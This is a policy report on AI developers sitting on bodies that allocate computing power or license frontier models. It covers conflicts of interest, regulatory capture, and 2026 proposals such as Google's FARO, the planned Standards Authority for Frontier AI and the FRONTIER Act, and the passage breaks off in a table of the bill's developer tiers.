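# AI developers as members of the bodies that allocate computing power or license AI models

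## What these bodies decide and how a developer's seat can affect a decision

AI developers have begun to ask for a role in bodies whose decisions would affect their business. Some of these bodies allocate scarce computing power, and others would decide whether a company may release a powerful AI model. A developer with a seat on either kind of body brings knowledge that outsiders often lack, but it also stands to gain or lose from the decisions.

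Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, which developers use to train and run AI models. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains models and would itself need an allocation or a licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the hardware as a rivalrous physical good, meaning that only one user can occupy a chip at a time. Officials can also count and track chips much more easily than talent. A board can therefore divide compute among applicants, as it might divide water or radio spectrum.

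An allocation body divides a limited supply of computing power among applicants. If a public programme has one million chip-hours to give and receives requests for four million, every hour it gives one applicant is an hour the others can't have. A licensing body decides whether a product may go to market at all. In AI the product would be a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Rule-writers usually define these models by the amount of computation used in training, by measured capability or by the developer's spending. A licensing board could in principle approve every model, since approving one uses up nothing. Its decisions still affect competition, because a competitor whose model waits three months for a decision loses three months of customers.

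### Which bodies exist and which are plans

Public programmes already allocate compute, but as of December 2026 no known body with developers among its members has legal power to license frontier models. The United States tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework lists voluntary commitments to the White House, state measures such as California's SB 53, and evaluations before release with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. Those evaluations are partnerships and do not license a model for release. Governments also appoint industry figures to advisory councils, which make recommendations but leave the decision to officials.

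The licensing bodies are proposals, most of them from the summer of 2026. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Later that month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government.

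In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of three company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power from its first day to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under government supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

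Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews, for which developers would submit models 30 days before a broad release. SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as writing that once the review had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it to reach the US market. The review would then in effect be a licence. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration was also considering a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone ahead with plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027.

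### The case for a seat

Supporters of these plans argue mainly from expertise and speed. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls an industry-backed organisation "nimble" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The reasoning is that a test written for last year's models may miss what this year's can do, and the people who trained the new model are likely to notice first. A board of practitioners could amend the test between two meetings, while a legislature might need years.

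Another argument for giving developers a seat is that they control the unreleased versions of their models and the records of their training, so outsiders can run some tests only with their help. These bodies also need staff and money. FARO would pay competitive salaries to attract specialists, according to Tech Policy Press. Asianet Newsable reports in *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* that some members of the working group behind the planned standards authority think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

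These are good reasons for a board to draw on developers' knowledge, but weaker reasons to give developers a vote, because a board can hire specialists, call developers as witnesses and make access to the model a condition of the licence. The best argument for a seat is probably speed, since a board that must first ask for advice will take longer to change a test. The proposals differ on membership. Hassabis's essay names independent technical experts and open-source representatives for the board, whereas FARO's governors would include industry representatives. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which are not disinterested.

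### Five conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest arises when a member's private interest, or their employer's, could influence a decision the member must make for the public. On an AI body, it can take at least five forms.

1. The member's own application: an employee of a developer helps to score requests for chips in a round in which that developer has applied.
2. A rival's application: an employee of a developer reviews a competitor's model a month before the employer plans to release its own.
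3. An interest that the whole industry shares: every developer on a licensing board would prefer a cheaper safety test.
4. A financial tie: a professor on the board owns shares in a developer, or consults for a cloud company that has a contract to supply one.
5. Hopes of a future job: a government official on the board expects to apply to a developer when the term ends.

In an allocation round, a member has nearly the same conflict of interest whether the application is its own or a rival's, because all applicants draw on one pool. On a licensing board, the two conflicts differ. A member with nothing pending can still profit from a competitor's delay, and may learn from the file what the competitor is about to sell. Whether the application is the member's own or a competitor's, the file names a party, so the body can tell who should withdraw from the matter, a step known as recusal. An interest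 shared by the whole industry doesn't single out any member, and recusing everyone who had it would leave no developers to take part.

Some people who don't work for a developer own shares in one or hope to be hired by one, so the label "independent" needs checking. The field is small, and ties already overlap. Asianet Newsable lists Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser to the planned standards authority. He advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. That tie should be disclosed, but it isn't evidence of a bad decision. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which former policymakers went on to advise or work for major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

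### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

A conflict of interest exists before a body makes any decision, whereas regulatory capture is the claim that an industry then steered regulation, by its own action, away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his 1971 article never used the phrase.

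Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, firms with political power most want control over the entry of rivals, and they value cash less because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938. He also compared state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were tighter where railroads mostly ran short hauls, the business in which trucks threatened them most. That factor, together with the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads, accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

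In another of Stigler's examples, the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959. The smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. A board that allocates compute would therefore not necessarily favor larger developers.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, and critics have attacked that step. A critique in ProMarket objects to the words "as a rule". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, go further. Every regulation shifts income, they note, following the economist Roger Noll, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In their definition, capture requires that the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and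 towards the industry. Somebody who alleges it ought to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence of motive alone or benefit alone does not meet this test. One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that an interested observer predicted capture.

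Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains overall. They call capture corrosive when firms make rules less strict, or enforcement weaker, than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest.

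Suppose that an AI licensing board exempts a class of models after a developer's representative has argued for the exemption. Anyone accusing the developer of improperly influencing the board would first have to establish what the board was for. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes. That works for a board that a legislature created, but a private standards body has no obvious equivalent. Intent would be even harder to establish, because the companies hold most of the drafts and messages that might show it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. That standard seems right for a scholar making an accusation but much too demanding for someone designing a board, who can restrict a member simply because of the member's tie to a developer.

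### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

If Stigler was right, developers can be expected to use their seats to keep newcomers out. There is some reason to worry about this because, according to Axios, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, while startups would find it harder to get certified. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

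The most detailed interview evidence predates all of the 2026 proposals. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed the expert a table of ways in which industries influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

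| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| Deference to the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. The majority feared weak rules or none, the result of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed the use of policy against competitors, and one of them thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. Nobody suggested that companies were trying at the time to achieve capture through the structure of governing institutions.

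That last answer is the most out of date, because companies have since proposed such institutions and started to plan one. The counts record how often experts called a channel important, not how well it worked. They come from a small, non-random sample, and the table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues say that influence may change once regulation begins, and that some industry participation is desirable because it brings expertise.

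### The stages at which a seat matters

A developer with a seat can influence a body before any vote by helping to decide which problems it takes up. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence. One of them thought the time before a draft exists was perhaps the most important, because it fixes the framing. A critic in Tech Policy Press similarly complains that Google, through its white paper, is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A developer on a board could shape the agenda without meaning any harm, by proposing to spend the year on the risks that its own staff understand best.

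The body must also decide who falls under its rules. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second but runs at 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer needs a licence if the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations but not if it is 10<sup>26</sup>, in which case the body never votes on the model. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act.

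A threshold can also leave competitors out of the first round of assessment. According to 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information, the planned standards authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered in the first round, but could come under the standards later, when their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that those developers would then have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

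The body next considers evidence, which a developer can influence even without a seat. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies that withheld information about training data and supplied favourable examples of responsible use. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more and can produce more of the statistics. A developer with a seat can also help choose the test. If that developer also supplies the results, the body needs someone else who can repeat the test.

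Recusal rules tend to focus on the vote, which is the easiest stage to observe. But a member who is recused only from the vote may already have helped choose the question, the threshold and the test. Under Hassabis's timetable, a reviewer could also have seen a rival's model up to 30 days before its broad release, and would keep that knowledge even after abstaining.

These bodies also have to enforce their decisions. An allocation body has to check whether a project used its chips as promised, and a licensing body has to act when a released model breaks its conditions. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said less about enforcement, probably because nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. One interviewee recalled that regulators had let technology companies break older rules, in some cases for ten years, because the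 regulators did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Private auditors may do much of the checking in AI. The planned standards authority would set their qualifications, according to Asianet Newsable, so the companies behind the authority could influence who is allowed to inspect them.

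## The US frontier AI standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, the leading US developers were asking for a standards body supervised by the federal government. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without federal supervision. Who sits on the board matters more under this plan than under the earlier ones, because a federal supervisor could have overruled the companies.

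### Two forerunners

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to promote safe development and share good practice. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Harrison Dupré called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club". The forum has no power over releases, so a member that ignores its advice can still sell its model. According to 李, a person who had worked with the forum doubted that another such organisation would solve the problem of governing AI. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution.

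In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security went further by giving developers seats on a government board. The 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. These executives could influence which risks the government focused on, but neither forerunner of the planned standards body let a developer vote on a competitor's model.

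### Improvised controls on releases

At the start of June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and later that month the government took the much blunter step of barring foreign nationals from using the company's best models. It did this through an export control, a type of rule that governments normally use to keep goods and technology from going abroad. Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

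Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes two and a half weeks of negotiation over the models' return, with no established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies complained that the government's measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

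For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system, run by officials without published criteria. This makes Stigler's theory harder to apply. A company that asks for regulation in a free market may well want protection from competitors. In June 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a government that could suddenly hold up a model, and a standards body offered them predictable rules. Wanting such rules is also self-interested, but a small competitor would want them too.

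### Google's FARO

Google's white paper, published the same month, gives the most detailed of the companies' designs. The FARO's rules would bind its members, subject to a federal agency's "ultimate veto". Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervisor. The paper's precedents include FINRA, state bar associations, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, and the American Medical Association. The last is a poor match because it is a membership association, and state boards license doctors.

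Google leaves open how many board seats would go to independent directors and how many to industry representatives. It says the mix is meant to balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market". The usual argument for giving developers seats is that they know the technology. On Google's reasoning, industry directors would also represent the interest in fast releases. Every developer on the board would share that interest, so recusal could not remove it.

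Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google thinks the amount of training computation is a poor measure of danger, but would accept a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations until a capability test replaced it. The test would measure whether a model can give meaningful help with cyberattacks, or expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Either the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or the FARO would write the test. If the FARO wrote it, a board that included industry representatives would decide which competing companies had to join and obey.

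Until the FARO had its own standards, the audits would be procedural. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and a professional audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. A developer whose framework set a very lenient pass mark for a biological risk test could therefore pass its audit by running the test and applying that mark. Google expects the audits to become substantive once the FARO has adopted technical benchmarks.

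Google adds three protections for the audited company:

- auditors would work from a predefined set of documents;
- the company could respond to the findings, with a plan for correcting them, before the auditor finalised the report;
- the final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

There are good reasons to keep audits secret, since one might describe a security hole that an attacker could use or a training method that a competitor would like to copy. But the FARO's board would include competitors, and Google does not say whether industry directors could read audits of one another's companies. A rule that kept audits from the public but let those directors read them would not protect a company's methods from its competitors. Letting independent staff read the full report and publishing a summary without the sensitive details would solve most of the problem.

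Google wants the FARO to base its rules on Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and similar documents from other leading labs. Such rules would require little change from those labs, whereas a newcomer would have to build the procedures from nothing. Anyone writing a first standard will naturally look at existing practice, so this isn't proof of an attempt to keep newcomers out. But it gives the independent directors a reason to ask which parts of a framework reduce risk and which only reflect how one company is organised.

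Google hopes that governments outside the United States would sign reciprocity agreements, so that a model the FARO had verified would count as verified in their countries too. A developer that influenced the FARO's tests would then influence entry to several markets.

### What Hassabis's essay proposes

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his essay on July 14. Axios reports that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. The essay is short, and journalists' accounts differ on some of the details it leaves out.

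Hassabis wants "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" on the board, but does not say what share of the seats they would hold or whether developers would have any. The phrase "majority-independent board", since used to describe the plan, seems to come from Axios, which interviewed him for an article on the day the essay appeared. Axios wrote that he envisioned such a board, with Turing Award winners and other experts alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It did not put the phrase in quotation marks, so Hassabis may have said it or the reporter may have condensed a longer answer.

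Other accounts describe the board differently. The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal describes a board of independent technical experts who would review models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) adds that developers would "presumably" have representatives. The safeguard of an independent majority comes from an interview, not from the essay. On a board of eleven, it would require at least six independent members, while the essay's wording would allow two independent experts, two open-source representatives and seven employees of developers.

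Hassabis writes that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire excellent specialists and pay for large-scale testing. He doesn't explain who would set the contributions. This would be a particular weakness in the voluntary period, when a developer unhappy with a test could threaten to stop both paying and submitting models.

Developers would share their models for the voluntary review "up to 30 days before release", in Hassabis's wording. That makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still be within the limit. Kahn misstated this as at least 30 days, which would always give the testers a month. A short review gives a rival on the board less time to exploit what it learns, but it also limits what the testers can find.

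The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and would update them as models improved. Models below the threshold would be exempt, whoever made them. Hassabis expects companies to want the label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may be true while the review is voluntary. Once it became compulsory, the label would bring burdens as well as prestige, and a developer on the board could gain from raising or lowering the threshold, depending on whether it wanted a smaller competitor to bear those burdens.

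The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the labs. It would later build its own tests and keep them secret from the labs to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on a known test without being safer or more capable in general. But developers would have seats on the board, and a test is no longer secret from a developer if one of that developer's employees can see it as a board member. The simplest solution would be to let the board approve the aims and methods of testing while only the staff see the questions.

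Hassabis writes that the body could do more if the situation became serious, including coordinating a slowdown in development among the frontier labs. He doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide on it. Of the body's powers, this one would affect competition most. A pause that began the week after a developer finished training its new model would keep that developer ahead for as long as the pause lasted, but the developer could lose its lead if the pause began a week earlier. Each developer on the board would know how far along its own training was, but the other members might not.

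### The Treasury plan and how it stalled

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. According to Claims Journal, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

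Unlike the companies' versions, the plan gave Wall Street a role. Banks and other financial firms wanted protection against cyberattacks that used AI, and they would have set safety standards jointly with the technology industry. Their involvement might have helped offset the interest that all developers share. A bank that buys AI models and fears attacks by them has reason to want a demanding test, even if every developer would prefer an easy one. But banks have their own interests, and some invest in developers or arrange their financing.

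Much remained unsettled, including the kind of assessments, the source of funding and the SEC's exact role. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the grid body that Google cites, so Kahn goes too far in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The SEC's existing powers concern securities markets, so Congress would probably have had to extend them before a body under the SEC could make AI developers submit their models.

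Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has generally opposed systems like licensing, but he thought the idea was better than direct government regulation.

Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI, the government's own testing centre, after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Yet the White House was considering a plan that would give developers a larger role in writing the standards.

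The Treasury plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 attributes the halt to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in further.

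The two explanations are compatible, since public opposition from two powerful executives could have weakened support among officials. But both rest on anonymous sources, and neither shows how many officials changed their minds because of Zuckerberg and Huang. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is much more evidence of the industry's actions than of their effects. If 李's account is right, the companies with the most influence over federal policy that summer were Meta and Nvidia, neither of which had asked to help run a regulator.

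### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed the body before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information reported the body's tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

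李's summary of that report gives SAFA four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before developers deploy their models;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how each lab should carry out the safety promises it has already made voluntarily;
- certify independent auditors and audit organisations.

The list includes no power to stop a release, and Stan notes that reports had not explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. SAFA would therefore not be a licensing body at first. It could come close to being one if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked its approval, or if the government later made its standards compulsory.

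A working group from the companies was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar. But 李 writes that the companies had not formally approached some of the candidates, and that others might no longer be under consideration.

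The list includes both Republicans and Democrats, which could help a private body survive a change of government. Political balance would not by itself make the body independent, because the companies would still choose the people meant to hold them to account. The reports do not describe any outside body that could reject a nominee or stop the companies from dismissing a chief executive they disliked.

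Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates frontier models, was one possible scientific adviser. METR's staff would bring experience that few people outside the developers have. But if SAFA certifies the organisations that may evaluate models, METR could apply, and Barnes would then be advising on the conditions for entry to her own field. She could recuse herself from a decision on METR's certificate, but it would be harder to do so when advising on the general standard, which would affect METR and all its competitors.

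#### Would SAFA test models itself?

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests or only write standards for others. Some members wanted to add tests to those CAISI already runs. The group had also not decided how the two organisations would divide the work.

The conflict of interest would depend on whether SAFA tested models or only wrote standards. If it tested models, staff funded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have access to a fourth company's unreleased model. They would need strict confidentiality rules, and probably a ban on moving straight to a job at a competitor. If SAFA only wrote standards, its staff would handle fewer secrets, but the three companies would still influence what every tester looked for.

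Even if CAISI has too little money and too few specialists, that does not by itself justify an industry-run tester, because a levy on developers could fund the federal centre and let it hire more staff. However, Congress would have to approve a levy, while the companies can found a private organisation without waiting for Congress.

### The White House accord and the position in December

On September 29, five days after the SAFA report, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that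 AI companies should police themselves.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which overlaps with SAFA's purpose. The accord has a broader membership than the SAFA plan because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed new federal rules. However, the reports describe no independent members at these meetings and no permanent staff.

In October Trump set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days from October 4. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents. If it recommends compulsory reporting, the government would take over part of a job planned for SAFA.

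In early December the six companies agreed on dates with the task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
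| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates could leave SAFA with less to decide. It was to certify auditors, but the companies would be hiring theirs by the end of December, possibly before SAFA existed. Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, and no date was set for the auditors to finish. If SAFA introduced certification later, it would have to certify firms already at work, and its founders would have an interest in approving the auditors they had just hired.

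As of early December 2026, the last reported schedule for SAFA, from September, was a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator has claimed that it launched in October, but no announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic is known to support this, so SAFA is best described as still a plan. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has said he will spend more time on policy, and on December 4 he was in London supporting a separate set of AI principles.

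### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that companies can regulate themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" and predicted conflicts of interest (quoted in Kahn). Others point to FINRA, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused of favouring the brokerages that fund it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

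In October, David Robinson, who had recently left a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). He noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of one another. Supporters of industry bodies cite the same speed in their favor, arguing that legislators cannot keep up. Robinson worries that a voluntary system leaves companies free to decide, every few weeks, how cautious to be.

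The usual reply is that the administration has ruled out a licensing agency, so the alternative to an industry body may be nothing, or a return to the improvised orders of June. Kahn concludes that a FINRA-like body might be the closest thing to regulation available under the current government. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the reviews compulsory. SAFA, as reported, has no such plan. Bengio's conditions would help to distinguish a temporary arrangement from a permanent way of avoiding regulation.

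The lack of a federal supervisor also has defenders. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. June's events give his argument some force. A government that can freeze a model overnight can also favour a company it likes, and it could do so through a supervisor answerable to the president. But this risk does not justify dependence on three developers, and SAFA would need protection from both them and the White House.

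#### Meta and Nvidia

Zuckerberg objects to coordination itself. ETV Bharat reports that Meta prefers a decentralised approach, in which each company takes responsibility for the safety of its own products, and does not want any public or private body to govern AI. A serious argument for this approach is that if companies test in different ways, one may find a danger that the others missed, whereas a single standard can spread a mistake to every model. Meta also has a direct interest, because it would have to follow rules that its competitors had started to write. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, and a slowdown could reduce demand for them.

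Neither the objectors nor Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can represent the public, because both sides have interests of their own, though those interests don't make the objections wrong or SAFA a bad idea. The weakness in Meta's position is that a failure of one company's model can harm people who never dealt with that company. Individual responsibility works best when someone can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. The harm from a large cyberattack or a biological weapon could be impossible to trace and more than the company could pay for.

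#### Coordination or a cartel

The other objection comes from competition law. Three of the strongest companies in a market would agree on common rules, and perhaps on how fast to develop their products. Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, has accused them of acting as a cartel. Cohere does accept some common standards. In November it joined Anthropic, OpenAI and several governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promise to follow shared technical standards and allow some independent testing, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Google and Meta did not sign.

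The labs argue for coordination on the grounds that a company loses customers if it is cautious alone. Suppose three developers are each ready to release a model, and one waits six weeks to test for dangerous capabilities. It loses customers to the other two, whose untested models reach the public anyway. If all three wait, each roughly keeps its market position, and the models get six weeks of testing before the public uses them. Lawfare published a proposal for federally supervised self-regulation that treats this collective action problem as central to AI risk, and Google's white paper links to it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, and in the same speech called for national and international standards.

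The same example would also fit a cartel. Three companies that agree to delay a cheaper product also keep their positions, and their customers pay more in the meantime. The safety agreement differs in that the public gets something in return for the delay. The three companies are badly placed to judge whether it does, because each may profit from the delay even if the tests are useless.

Competitors in many industries agree on how to test a product, and competition law usually tolerates this when the test is open to all and has a technical purpose. An agreement on when to train or release a model invites much closer scrutiny because it limits what reaches the market. SAFA's reported tasks are mostly closer to agreements on testing. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be an agreement on training or release, and he proposed it for a body with federal oversight. If SAFA held that power instead,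 there would be no federal overseer to decide on the public's behalf whether a slowdown was justified.

Federal supervision might also have given the companies a legal defence, because courts have sometimes held that close regulation by a federal agency displaces competition law. The accord is unlikely to provide one, since it is voluntary and creates no new rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the task force's committee on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. His agency also enforces competition law, so he might have to investigate how the companies coordinate to keep the safety promises he is helping to oversee.

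## Plans that keep developers off the licensing body

SAFA's founders would choose the people who run it. Other plans assign the checking of AI models to officials or to specialists who don't work for any developer. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill under which the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess developers' safety work. The department would not license the models, so a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. But the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation and open their records to it.

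### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

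| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

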